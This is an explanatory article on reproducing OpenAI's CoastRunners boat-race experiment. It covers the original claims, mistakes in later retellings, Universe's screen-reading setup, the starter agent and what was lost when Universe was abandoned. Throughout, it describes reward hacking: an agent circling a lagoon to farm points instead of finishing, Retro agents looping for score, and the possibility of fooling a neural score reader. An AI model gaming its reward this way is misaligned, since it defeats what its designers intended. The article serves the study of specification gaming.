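# Rerunning OpenAI's boat-race reward hack after the end of Flash and Universe

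## The boat-race result and what was published about it

CoastRunners is a computer game in which the player races a speedboat around a course against other boats. In December 2016, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reported on a program that OpenAI had trained to play the game. The program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets over and over, and outscored human players without heading for the finish. Researchers have retold the result ever since as a simple example of a machine learning system that optimizes what its designers measured instead of what they wanted.

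Nobody can repeat the experiment today as OpenAI ran it. OpenAI has abandoned Universe, the platform that connected its agents to the game, and Adobe has withdrawn Flash, which the game very probably ran on. A rerun here means a new test on the original game file, using whatever player and training code still work. It has to start from what OpenAI claimed, and establishing that takes some care because OpenAI's post is brief.

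Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The reward function is the rule that turns events in the environment into these numbers. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the behaviour that yields the most reward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and an episode (one attempt from start to end) lasts $T$ steps, training pushes up the expected value of $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$, usually with later rewards discounted a little. Training optimises only this total, so it gives the agent no incentive to cross a finish line that carries no reward.

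Designers often cannot write what they want as such a rule, or the event they want is so rare that an untrained agent would never reach it by chance. They then reward something easier to measure, called a proxy reward, which in games is usually the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes an example from a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack. The goal of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and get out again. Many of the high-scoring agents instead stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, because kills raised the score.

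Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means gaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. It does not require a bug in the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, attributes the problem to how designers specify the task rather than to a failure of the learning algorithm.

Flash was a format for web animations and games, and Flash Player was Adobe's program for running them, either as a browser plug-in or as a standalone "projector". Developers compiled a finished game into a SWF file, which holds its code, graphics and sound. An emulator is independent software that imitates the original player so that SWF files can run without it. Ruffle is the main Flash emulator, and *CaiRL* (2022), a toolkit of training environments, uses two older ones, Lightspark and Gnash. A container image packages a program with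 the software it needs. OpenAI packaged the programs in Universe this way, using a tool called Docker. *FlashRL* (2018), a platform for training agents on Flash games, already gave as its motive that browsers were dropping Flash and that good training environments might disappear with it.

### The post of 21 December 2016

Clark and Amodei published the boat-race result sixteen days after OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced the platform, which let an agent operate ordinary programs by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. CoastRunners was one of the games OpenAI had been training agents on. Most people would think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of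 finishing the race, so it had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark that tested how well reinforcement learning systems handle racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players and, according to the post, higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

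That short account contains four separate claims:

1. The scoring lets a loop outscore a normal finish.
2. An agent trained on the score finds the loop.
3. The agent beats human players by 20 percent on average.
4. The agent's score exceeds what is possible by completing the course normally.

These claims need different evidence, although people usually repeat them as one finding, and a rerun could easily confirm some and leave others open. Claim 1 is about the game alone, so anyone with a working copy could check it without machine learning, by steering to the lagoon, circling, and comparing the score with that of an ordinary race. Claim 2 involves a learning algorithm, and the choice of algorithm may decide the outcome. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses. An agent that fails to find the lagoon in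 a rerun would therefore be weak evidence against claim 2 and no evidence against claim 1.

Claims 3 and 4 compare the agent with two different yardsticks, and together they imply something that the post does not spell out. Call the agent's average score $A$, the human average $H$, and the best score anyone could get while finishing normally $M$. Claim 3 is that $A = 1.2H$. Claim 4, if it refers to the same average, is that $A > M$. If the human players raced normally, their average cannot have been higher than the best normal run, so

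$$H \le M < 1.2H.$$

A perfect finishing run would then beat the average human by less than a fifth, which is quite a low ceiling. It could be right if the course has a fixed number of targets and a practised player hits most of them. But Clark and Amodei did not explain how they knew the best possible normal score, and by "possible" they may have meant something looser, such as the best score anyone at OpenAI had managed. Claim 4 may also refer to the agent's best episode rather than its average, in which case the ceiling would be higher. Claim 4 has the least visible support of the four claims.

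The agent scored 120 percent of human performance on the benchmark, so it would have appeared as a success in a table of scores. Its failure became obvious only to someone watching the boat.

The rest of the post proposes remedies. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all humans would try to complete the course. People could rate its episodes or share control with it, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing. Clark and Amodei warned that, with this last approach, an agent trained on many games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might treat it as lightly in a setting where it is serious. They did not report testing any of these remedies on CoastRunners.

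### What the post leaves out

OpenAI did not name the learning algorithm, state the training time or release code. It also did not give the number of training runs, the track, the episode length, or how many people the human average was based on and how good they were at the game. These omissions are unremarkable in a blog post meant to illustrate a point, but they leave no published procedure for a rerun to follow, and some matter more than others.

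Episode length is probably the biggest problem with the comparison, because a loop earns points for as long as it runs. Suppose the lagoon loop earns points at a steady rate and a human player's score stops growing at the finish line. An agent that is 20 percent ahead after a certain length of play would be 140 percent ahead after twice that length (2 × 1.2 = 2.4) and 40 percent behind after half of it. So the figure in claim 3 depends on when the episode ended at least as much as on how well the agent drove. Claim 4 also depends on episode length. If the loop earns $\rho$ points a minute and the targets never stop reappearing, it overtakes the best normal finish, a score of $M$, once play has lasted longer than $M/\rho$ minutes. A time limit inside the game would settle the length of play, but the post does not mention one. It also does not explain whether the count stopped or a new race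 began after a human player crossed the line.

The human average is nearly as hard to interpret. It depends on the players' experience, since ten people who had never seen the game would set a very different baseline from one engineer who had played it for a week. It also depends on whether OpenAI told the players to win the race or to score points. Only players trying to score would have been doing the same task as the agent. They would go out of their way for targets that someone trying to win would pass up because they lie off the fastest line, and they might discover the lagoon.

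Because the post doesn't give the number of runs, "on average" could refer to many episodes played by one trained agent or to several agents that OpenAI trained separately from different random starting points. The post's wording ("an RL agent", "our agent") suggests a single agent. If so, claim 2 means only that this happened at least once. How often it would happen again is unknown.

Later accounts by the people involved supply almost none of the missing details. For a longer treatment, the post refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five research problems connected with accidents in machine learning, with a wrong objective function as one source. That paper appeared in June 2016, six months before the post, so it is not a source for the experiment's settings. Almost nine years after the post, Clark (2025) retold the story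 in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he published in his newsletter Import AI. He added that Amodei found the behaviour and said he loved the boat because it "explains the safety problem". He also recalled that the post included a screen recording of the agent playing, but he gave no details of the algorithm, the track or the human players. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for new details on many of their anecdotes, but they list the 2016 post as the only source for this one.

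### Whether CoastRunners was a Flash game

OpenAI did not call CoastRunners a Flash game in the post. The case for it is circumstantial, though fairly good.

The boat-race game was probably a Flash game. The text description of the lead image in OpenAI's post calls it a screenshot of a "web game interface", with boats on a narrow channel of water. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, DeepMind Release Software Platforms To Train AI To Simulate Human Skills* reported that Universe launched with more than 1,000 Flash games, Atari 2600 games, and environments in which an agent works its way through website interfaces. OpenAI hoped to add HTML5 games, which run in a browser without a plug-in, later, so a web game on Universe in December 2016 would have been a Flash game. It likely came from Kongregate, a site that hosts web games. Clark's *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, published on the site's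 developer blog, explained that Universe relied in part on Kongregate's games.

Each step is uncertain. Someone may have written the image description years after the post. The list in Tom's Hardware may have been incomplete, and an internal benchmark could have included games that OpenAI never released publicly. These possibilities are not strong reasons for doubt, and no rival explanation fits the evidence as well, but the evidence is weaker than a statement from OpenAI or a SWF file containing the lagoon would be.

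It is also unclear which file to look for. Jori Games' *Coast Runners*, a page on a games portal, offers a speedboat game of the same name. The player steers with the arrow keys or W, A, S and D, races against other boats, makes jumps, and has nine circuits to complete. This seems to be the right game, but the match rests only on the name and general description. The page gives finishing first as the goal and doesn't mention targets, points or Flash. If it is the same game, the fact that OpenAI's post doesn't identify the track matters more, because the lagoon might be on only one of the nine circuits.

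### Errors in the retellings

Most people learn about the boat race from secondhand summaries, and several of these differ from OpenAI's post in ways that would mislead anyone trying to rerun it.

The most serious mistake is calling CoastRunners an Atari game. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, written to accompany the 2025 textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, makes this mistake in an account otherwise close to the original. It names Universe, describes the score as built into the game, and correctly reports the lagoon and the 20 percent figure. Dharna and colleagues go further and place CoastRunners in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard framework for training agents on Atari 2600 games. Both cite the post, which doesn't contain the word Atari. A reader who believed them would look for a cartridge image that very probably doesn't exist and set up an emulator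 for the wrong machine. They might also get the timing wrong, since OpenAI described Universe environments as running in real time, while researchers commonly run Atari emulators much faster.

*AI Finds A Way*, which sets out to verify the accuracy of its anecdotes, also makes some smaller errors about the boat race. It misquotes a passage from the post, changing the score the "player" earned to the score the "agent" earned. It attributes the passage to Amodei and colleagues, whose 2016 paper came out before the post. It also describes the targets as a source of "additional" points, which implies that the game awards points for racing too. According to the post, the game gives no points for progress around the course. This matters for checking claim 1, because a large bonus for finishing would raise the score that the loop has to beat.

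The account in Krakovna and colleagues is wrong in a subtler way. They write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds to guide an agent towards a goal it would otherwise be slow to reach. This is defensible as an analysis, since the targets lie along the route and presumably draw human players forward, but it is misleading as a description of the experiment. In OpenAI's post, the points belong to the game itself, and OpenAI chose to use the game's score as the reward. Someone who took the DeepMind version literally would add a new reward for green blocks, and would then be testing their own reward function. They might also conclude that the researchers caused the whole problem with an ill-judged addition, when OpenAI reported that the game's unmodified score, written for human players, was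 enough to produce the loop.

Clark describes the scene differently in his later speech. There, the boat heads for the centre of the course, drives through a single "high-score barrel", turns hard, bounces off some walls, sets itself on fire and returns to the same barrel. The post describes three targets in an isolated lagoon. He co-wrote both versions, but the 2016 post is the better guide because it was written when the experiment was fresh, and he had little need for the exact layout in a speech. The difference matters to anyone searching the map by hand, who could be looking for either one valuable barrel in mid-course or three ordinary targets around a side pool. The post's version also depends on timing, because each lap has to match the interval at which the targets reappear. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper on when a proxy can be exploited, calls the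 targets "powerups". That word usually means items that improve the boat, and nothing in the post suggests that these did.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the boat race under the title *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*. The entry dates the incident to 22 December in one place and to 21 December, marked as an estimate, in another. It names OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the injured party, and an automatic classifier has labelled the episode "post-deployment", although the agent was an internal experiment. These oddities would not undermine a rerun, but readers could mistake the entry for a second source for the result. Its one supporting report is the 2016 post, which the other retellings, apart from Clark's own recollection, also cite for the boat race. Wherever the 20 percent figure appears in the literature,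 it comes from one measurement that OpenAI described in a single sentence.

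## How Universe turned a Flash game into a training environment

The boat-race agent was connected to CoastRunners through a web browser, a remote desktop and a neural network that read numbers off the screen, and each of these could change what the agent received. OpenAI described this setup for Flash games in general when it launched Universe, but it never published a walk-through for CoastRunners. Applying the general description to the boat race assumes that CoastRunners ran like the platform's other Flash games. That is the natural reading of a post that names Universe as the software behind the experiment, though OpenAI may have modified its internal benchmark.

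### One step of the loop

Universe consisted of a client and a remote. The client was a Python library that ran in the same process as the agent. The remote was a Docker container that held the game and could run on the same computer or in a distant data centre. Programmers could use the pair like any environment in Gym, a toolkit that OpenAI had released in April 2016. The agent submitted an action by calling `step()` and got back an observation, a reward and a flag marking the end of the episode.

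When the Flash container started, it launched a TigerVNC server and a Python controller. VNC is a remote-desktop protocol that sends screen images one way and key and mouse events the other. The controller used Selenium, a tool for operating a browser from code, to open Chrome on the chosen game's page, which was inside the container. It then clicked through any menus that came before play. If CoastRunners lets the player pick a track, these clicks would have picked it, so the click script is one of the few places likely to show which track OpenAI used.

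Once the race was running, each step went like this:

1. The VNC server encoded the changes on the 1024 × 768 desktop and sent them to the client, which kept an up-to-date copy of the screen.
2. The agent took the latest copy, chose an action, and returned it as a list of events such as "press the up arrow".
3. The client passed the events to the VNC server. Chrome received them as if from a physical keyboard, and the game moved the boat.
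4. The controller, which was watching the same desktop, read the score and sent a reward over a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open for messages in both directions. The client queued the reward for the agent to collect through `step()`.

According to OpenAI's documentation for the client library, a key stayed down until the agent released it, so an agent could hold the up arrow by pressing it once and sending nothing more. When an episode ended, the browser reset and the agent had to press the key again.

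OpenAI chose this roundabout design because it worked with almost any program and needed no access to the program's code. It also let people play the same environments through an ordinary VNC viewer, and OpenAI suggested using human performance as a baseline. The human players in the boat-race comparison may therefore have played over VNC, with some of the same lag, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The design reduced speed and reliability. Packt's *MiniWoB++*, a textbook chapter on the successor to one of Universe's browser benchmarks, reports that the newer version dropped VNC, controlled the browser through Selenium alone, and became much faster and more stable.

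### Reading the score off the screen

Atari researchers get their rewards more directly. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a framework of the same name that identifies the accumulated score in each game. The reward is typically the change in that score from one frame to the next.

OpenAI could not do the same for Flash, because games stored the score in memory in such different ways that someone would have had to work out the storage separately for each of the 100 Flash games with reward functions in the first release. Many of the games showed a score on the screen, so OpenAI read that instead. Existing text-recognition software such as Tesseract worked well with standard fonts on clean backgrounds but poorly with unusual fonts, moving backgrounds, animations and objects in front of the digits. So OpenAI built its own score reader, a convolutional neural network (a type suited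 to images), and ran it inside the controller. The controller got its picture of the screen by connecting to the container's own VNC server. Lapan's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* gives a matching account, with a small "rewarder" program inside the same container as the game.

OpenAI gave no error rate for the reader and did not explain exactly how the controller turned a score into a reward. The obvious rule is the Atari one, where the reward is the rise in score since the last reading. Write $s_t$ for the true score at reading $t$ and $e_t$ for the reader's error. Then

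$$r_t = (s_t + e_t) - (s_{t-1} + e_{t-1}),$$

and the rewards over an episode add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (s_T - s_0) + (e_T - e_0).$$

Misreading the score in the middle of an episode doesn't change the total reward. If the reader reads 1,300 as 7,300 once, the agent gains 6,000 false points and loses them at the next correct reading. Training still suffers, because any action the agent takes between the two readings appears to lose 6,000 points. The errors also cancel only if the controller reports decreases in the score to the agent. A designer might reasonably filter out decreases, since the score in many games never falls, and then each reading that was too high would permanently inflate the agent's total.

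The score reader may also keep reporting an old value while something, such as an explosion, covers the digits, and then deliver the missing points all at once. This is mostly harmless mid-race, but no later reading corrects the error at the end of an episode, $e_T$. A results screen that replaces the in-race score could hide the last few points, and a bonus that appears only on that screen might never reach the agent. The game gives no points for progress around the course, but it could still give a bonus for finishing. Anyone checking by hand whether the loop outscores a normal race should record the in-race score and the final result separately.

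Rewards also arrived late. The controller had to receive the image and run the neural network on it, and the result then travelled on a separate channel from the pixels. The points for a target could reach the agent a step or more after the image of the boat hitting it. This probably did little harm to an agent learning to circle, since the boat would still have been in the lagoon when the points arrived.

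Reading errors probably did not create the lagoon loop. OpenAI described an agent that timed its laps to targets as they reappeared, and stray misreadings would not have tied its behaviour to the targets so closely. Reading errors could more easily have affected the 20 percent lead over human players. If OpenAI took the agent's scores from the score reader and the human scores from people's own notes, a systematic error in the reader would have affected only the agent's scores.

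The score reader also made a different kind of reward hacking possible. In the boat-race post, OpenAI warned that a neural network used to extrapolate rewards could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. Universe already used a neural network to read the score, so an agent could in principle have gained points by producing screens that the network misread. By OpenAI's account, though, the boat earned its points in the game itself.

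### A game that does not wait

Universe ran its games at their ordinary speed, and they continued whether or not the agent acted. OpenAI warned in its documentation that a successful agent could not take "thinking breaks". *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports that its Atari emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 in real time, which is fast enough to simulate an hour of play in 36 seconds.

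The system sent screen images at up to 60 frames a second, and by default the client let an agent act just as often. OpenAI often used a much lower rate. In its experiments with slither.io, an online snake game, one agent generally controlled 32 copies of the game at 5 frames a second. The rate was low because the learning algorithms of the time struggled to connect events that were many steps apart. At 5 decisions a second, the boat carries on with whatever keys the agent last pressed for 200 milliseconds, or 12 frames at 60 frames a second, before the next decision.

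Lag adds to this. OpenAI measured an average "reaction time" of about 150 milliseconds over the public internet, made up of 110 for the image to arrive, 10 for the agent to compute an action and 30 for the action to take effect. The figure fell to 80 milliseconds on a local network and 40 on a single machine. OpenAI put the human average at around 250. The agent's reaction time doesn't include the wait for its next decision, which can be up to 200 milliseconds if something happens on the screen just after the agent has taken its latest image. The last column of the table below adds this wait to the reaction time.

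| Where the agent and game ran | Reaction time | Frames at 60 a second | Longest delay at 5 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | 150 ms | 9 | 350 ms (21 frames) |
| Local network | 80 ms | about 5 | 280 ms (about 17 frames) |
| One machine | 40 ms | 2 to 3 | 240 ms (about 14 frames) |

These are frames of the remote desktop. A SWF file sets its own frame rate, which may be lower than 60, so the boat race could advance fewer steps between decisions than the desktop has frames.

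The delays matter because the lagoon loop depends on timing. If the boat arrives just before a target reappears, it misses the target and has to go round again. If it arrives slightly late, it loses only the extra time. An agent with imprecise control does best to leave a margin. Suppose each target takes $P$ seconds to reappear and the boat arrives $m$ seconds after that on every lap. Compared with perfect timing, the loop loses a fraction

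$$\frac{m}{P+m}$$

of its points. OpenAI did not publish $P$. If it were 10 seconds, a margin of 0.35 seconds would cost about 3 percent. At 3 seconds it would cost about 10 percent, which is a large amount to set against a 20 percent lead over human players. So a rerun with less lag could produce a higher score from the same loop, and a score that differs somewhat from OpenAI's would not by itself cast doubt on the original result.

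An agent can learn to allow for a steady lag by turning a little early, but irregular lag is harder to handle because the same key press takes effect at a different point on the circle each time. OpenAI's tests with Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, give some idea of how much this matters. With Pong running at four times normal speed, its agent learned to win comfortably within two hours when the agent and the game were close together in the cloud. The same agent had difficulty when the game was in the cloud and the agent was elsewhere. Pong is probably a harsher test of lag than the boat race, because the boat's circuit repeats and a small steering error need not lose a point, though collisions with other boats would have required quick corrections.

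Because the games ran in real time, the computer's speed could also affect the results. Many Flash games move objects by a fixed amount per frame, so they slow down when the browser cannot keep up. If CoastRunners moves the boat this way but times the targets' return in seconds, an overloaded machine would make each lap take longer while the targets returned as quickly as before. The loop would then earn fewer points in the time the targets take to return than it would on a fast machine, and the best circle would be a different size. The game's code would show which kind of timer it uses.

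### The public starter agent

Alongside the platform, OpenAI released code for a working agent. OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016) implements A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Several workers each play their own copy of the game and send updates to one shared neural network. The network has an "actor" output, which gives the probability of choosing each action, and a "critic" output, which estimates the reward still to come. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had estimated. In a stretch that has $n$ steps left, the comparison for the action at step $t$ is

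$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate for a given state of the game and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. If $A_t$ is positive, training makes the action more likely in similar situations, and if it is negative, less likely. The starter agent collects experience in stretches of 20 steps, or 4 seconds of play at 5 decisions a second. Because the game does not pause, one part of the program keeps playing while another computes the updates.

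The network passes each image through four convolutional layers and then an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps. This memory could help with the lagoon, since a single image may not show how long ago a target disappeared.

The code sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, which strongly affects how far ahead the agent plans. At 5 decisions a second, a point 20 seconds away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and a point a minute, or 300 steps, away counts for about 5 percent ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). An agent with these settings would have a strong incentive to take nearby targets and very little to head for a finish line a minute away, even if finishing carried a moderate bonus. If someone ran the same agent at 60 decisions a second without changing $\gamma$, a point's value would fall to 37 percent in less than two seconds. Anyone retraining the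 agent therefore needs to set the frame rate and discount factor together.

The file *envs.py* contains the settings for Flash games. The code crops the desktop image to the game, starting 84 pixels from the top and 18 from the left, which removes the surrounding browser window. It then shrinks the picture to 200 × 128 pixels and converts it to greyscale. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat race's targets as green blocks, which an agent would have to tell from the water by brightness and shape in greyscale.

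By default, the code also lets the agent press only one key at a time (left, right, up, down or X) or none. If the up arrow is the throttle, the agent cannot accelerate and turn at the same time, as a human player can. It could still circle by alternating between the two keys, but the circle would be slower or rougher. For the racing game Neon Race, OpenAI replaced the default with a list that includes up combined with left or right, and a comment in the code calls this a better choice for that game. The file has no special list for CoastRunners.

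Neon Race also gives the best public indication of how much training a Flash racing game needed. With 16 workers, the starter agent took one to two hours to reach 80 percent of the maximum score and about 12 hours to reach the maximum. The longer run amounts to 192 hours of play, or roughly 3.5 million decisions. OpenAI cautioned that it had tuned the code for Pong over VNC and did not guarantee its performance on other tasks.

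No public source shows that OpenAI used the starter agent in the boat-race experiment. It is plausible, because OpenAI published the agent in the same month and demonstrated it on a racing game. Amodei, who co-wrote the boat-race post, is also credited in the Universe launch post for the initial agent results and the reinforcement learning baselines. But the launch post gives one reason to think that OpenAI was also using other code. It reports that reinforcement learning worked on several racing Flash games after "standard tricks such as reward normalization", which means rescaling rewards so that a game with targets worth thousands of points does not produce far larger updates than a game with targets worth one. The starter agent's Flash settings and training loop do not include this step. A rerun with the starter agent would reasonably test whether a typical agent from 2016 finds the loop,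 but the evidence does not support calling it a repeat of OpenAI's training run.

The starter code ends an episode when the remote reports that the game is over or when play reaches a maximum number of steps set for that environment. If OpenAI's internal code worked similarly, the length of the boat's episodes, and therefore the size of its lead, may have depended on a setting outside the game.

### What is public about each layer

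OpenAI released the source code for Universe's client library, which ran on the agent's side, but distributed the remotes, which ran the games, only as finished container images. It promised to release the source code for the remotes later, and its documentation still listed this as a plan after OpenAI added a notice that it was abandoning Universe.

| Layer | What is public | What is missing for the boat race |
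|---|---|---|
| Game file | The name CoastRunners and a short description of play | The exact file and version, the track and the time for targets to reappear |
| Player | Flash, enabled inside Chrome, for Universe's Flash games in general | Confirmation that CoastRunners used it, and the version of Flash Player |
| Browser | Chrome under the control of Selenium, with automatic clicks through the menus | The Chrome version and the click script for CoastRunners |
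| Container | The name of the Flash image, its two servers and the ports they used | The source code, and confirmation that the boat race ran in the public image |
| Score reader | A convolutional neural network inside the controller | Its code, its error rate and the rule for turning scores into rewards |
| Client library | Complete source code and documentation | The version and frame rate that OpenAI used |
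| Agent | Complete source code for the A3C starter agent | The algorithm, settings and training time of the boat-race agent |

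## What was lost when OpenAI abandoned Universe

OpenAI gave up Universe in early April 2018, sixteen months after launching it. In an undated notice at the top of the client library's documentation, OpenAI calls the library deprecated, refers users to a newer one named Retro, and links to a post about a contest using Retro. That post, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), appeared on 5 April, and the repository that holds *envs.py* and the rest of the starter agent has been read-only since 7 April. Work on the client had probably slowed long before, since the last change OpenAI listed in the documentation dates from 8 February 2017.

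For a rerun, the loss of information that only OpenAI or its container image held is more serious than the loss of the software. A competent programmer could patch or replace most of the software.

### OpenAI's reasons

In the contest post, OpenAI described Retro as its second attempt to build a large collection of training environments. It said it had not got good results from the first, Universe, because the games did not wait for the agent, could run only in real time, and were "often unreliable due to screen-based detection of game state".

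The last of these matters for the boat race because the score reader was part of that detection, and "often unreliable" is the closest thing to a published error rate for it. The phrase describes the whole platform, and the digits in CoastRunners may have been easier to read than most, but it's another reason to treat the agent's 20 percent lead over human players as approximate.

The verdict is also gloomier than the launch post, in which OpenAI reported that its agent scored +17 in a fast version of Pong where humans managed only −11, and that reinforcement learning worked on several racing games. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI wanted a single agent that could apply what it learned in one game to hundreds of others, and agents that had each mastered one game did not come close to that goal. On this reading, the boat race belongs to the part of Universe that worked.

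Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's browser tasks, later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games were "a bit of a misstep" and that his own project, an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, came far too early. The contest post remains the best evidence of why OpenAI dropped the platform, since Karpathy was not explaining that decision.

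Restoring Universe perfectly would also bring back the faults that led OpenAI to abandon it. That might be worth doing to check the size of the agent's lead, which depended on the lag and the score reader, but the faults would only make it harder to check whether the lagoon loop outscores a normal finish.

### Why Gym Retro is no substitute

Gym Retro, the library that OpenAI recommended instead, runs console games on emulators. Its code repository, OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, lists systems including the Atari 2600, the Sega Genesis and several Nintendo machines, but not Flash. Each supported game comes with files that specify where variables such as the score are stored in memory, how those variables determine rewards, and when an episode ends, along with saved states at the start of levels.

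This method suits consoles because a console game usually keeps its score at a fixed address. Flash Player allocates memory while a game runs, so the score's address can change from one run to the next. Retro accepts any emulator that supports the common Libretro interface, so a developer could in principle add one for Flash, but they would still have to find the score in memory.

Retro did produce reward hacks similar to the boat race. *Gym Retro* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the full version, describes "reward farming" in numerous games, with agents collecting points instead of completing the mission. In *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*, the characters became stuck in endless loops that earned points quickly. The reward was the increase in the game's score, which Retro reads from memory, so a neural network misreading the screen could not have caused these loops. They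 make the boat-race result more believable because they show the same behaviour without the least reliable part of Universe, but they are no evidence about how CoastRunners awards points.

Retro can also save a run as a small file containing only the starting state and the sequence of button presses. If OpenAI had trained the boat on a system like this, it could have published a file that let anyone replay the agent's race. A list of key presses from Universe would have been far less useful, because the lag varied.

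OpenAI has since abandoned Retro too, archiving its repository on 29 May 2026. The code officially supports only Python 3.6 to 3.8. A maintained copy, Stable Retro, has replaced it. The Farama Foundation, which took over OpenAI's Gym toolkit, describes Stable Retro in *Third-party Environments* as a supported version with additional games and invites programmers to contribute more. Poliquin's *Stable Retro* (2026) lists support for Python 3.7 to 3.12. Stable Retro is the place to start for studying reward farming in console games, but it does not run SWF files.

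### Whether the public release included CoastRunners

OpenAI registered the public environments in a file of the client library, *universe/\_\_init\_\_.py*, under IDs such as "flashgames.DuskDrive-v0". Searching that file for CoastRunners, in the original library or a surviving copy, would show directly whether the game was in the public release. The full name is necessary because a search for "Coast" would also find CoasterRacer, a different racing game in the release.

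Without the file, the evidence is indirect and mixed. The public release certainly included racing games with rewards. OpenAI trained its starter agent on Neon Race, and an outside programmer's *coaster_racer_bot* learned to play CoasterRacer from the screen and the score that Universe read, and won an online coding challenge. At launch, OpenAI promised to release benchmarks within weeks, so it had reason to build them from games that the public could run.

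On the other hand, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the benchmark that contained CoastRunners as internal. OpenAI had sifted through more than 30,000 Flash games and released 1,000 of them, and it may well have experimented with games it had no permission to distribute. None of this evidence settles the question.

Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had reward functions, so an entry in the file would not by itself show that CoastRunners had one. According to OpenAI's documentation, the environments with rewards also had scripts that clicked through the start menus. If CoastRunners was one of these, the public container image held the game file, a click script that probably shows which track was used, and a score reader that could read the game's digits. If OpenAI released the game without a reward, the image would still contain the game file, but the training setup must have existed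 only inside the company.

OpenAI's Universe site also had a gallery of Flash environments where users could copy a game's ID, according to an answer in a programming forum thread started by GoingMyWay. An archived copy of that gallery would help check the file.

The starter agent also depends on the registry, because *envs.py* looks up each game's width and height there before it crops the screen. It would stop with an error if CoastRunners had no entry. Anyone who has the game could easily fix this, since a SWF file includes its dimensions.

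### The container image

OpenAI distributed all the Flash games in one container image, "universe.flashgames", on the public registry Quay. The client downloaded it automatically the first time someone started a Flash environment. The deprecation notice does not mention the images. The documentation below it still includes an invitation to download them freely, but that text predates the notice, so it is not evidence that the image is still there.

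A single download command would show whether Quay still supplies the image. If it does, the first step is to make several copies, since whoever controls the account could delete the image at any time. If Quay no longer supplies it, copies may survive on old laboratory machines or in their backups, because everyone who ran a Flash environment on their own computer had to download the whole image, and Docker keeps downloaded images until the user removes them.

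An image from 2016 may be in a format that current versions of Docker can't load. That would be inconvenient, but an older version of Docker in a virtual machine could load it. A virtual machine would also be safer, because OpenAI's instructions gave the container extended privileges on the host computer, which Selenium needed, and the browser inside has had no security updates for years. Separately, the Flash Player inside the image may no longer work.

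It may not be necessary to run the image at all. A container image is essentially a stack of file archives that anyone with a copy can unpack and read. This matters because there is no sign that OpenAI ever released the source code it promised for the remotes. *μniverse* (unixpickle, 2019) presents an alternative to Universe built on HTML5 games and lists the absence of "Docker containers without accompanying source code" among its advantages. But OpenAI wrote the program that controlled the remote in Python, which programmers usually distribute as readable text. The image could therefore contain the code that turned scores into rewards, along with the trained score reader, even though OpenAI never published either separately.

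If CoastRunners is not in the image, adding it would be harder. At launch OpenAI promised tools for integring new games "in upcoming weeks", with a test programme for early users in the meantime. More than a year later, *FlashRL* reported that OpenAI still did not let outside researchers add environments and that there was little documentation on how to contribute. A programmer could perhaps replace another game in the unpacked image with the CoastRunners file, but the menu clicks scripted for that game would be wrong and the score reader might not recognise CoastRunners' digits.

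### Permission to distribute the games

OpenAI distributed the Flash games "with consent from the rightsholders". It named dozens of partners, including individual developers and the large game portals Kongregate and Newgrounds, and asked other owners to let it package their games. It did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the consent had a time limit, ended with the platform, or allowed anyone except OpenAI to pass the games on.

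The need for permission affects whether the image survives. A university archive that found a copy could not assume that OpenAI's permission extended to the archive, and it would have to deal with the owners of up to 1,000 games. The problem is much smaller for a rerun, which needs permission from the owner of only one game. If CoastRunners turns out to be missing from the public release, consent might also explain why it was in an internal benchmark, but OpenAI did not give a reason.

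OpenAI avoided the difficulty with Retro by leaving the commercial games out. Users have to obtain the game files themselves, and OpenAI supplies a hash for each one, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Two laboratories can use the hash to confirm that they have the same version without distributing it. OpenAI published no such hash with the boat-race result. A researcher who finds a CoastRunners file today can compute its hash but has nothing to compare it with, unless someone finds the image with the game inside. Publishing that hash would at least make the next rerun easier to check.

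### The client library

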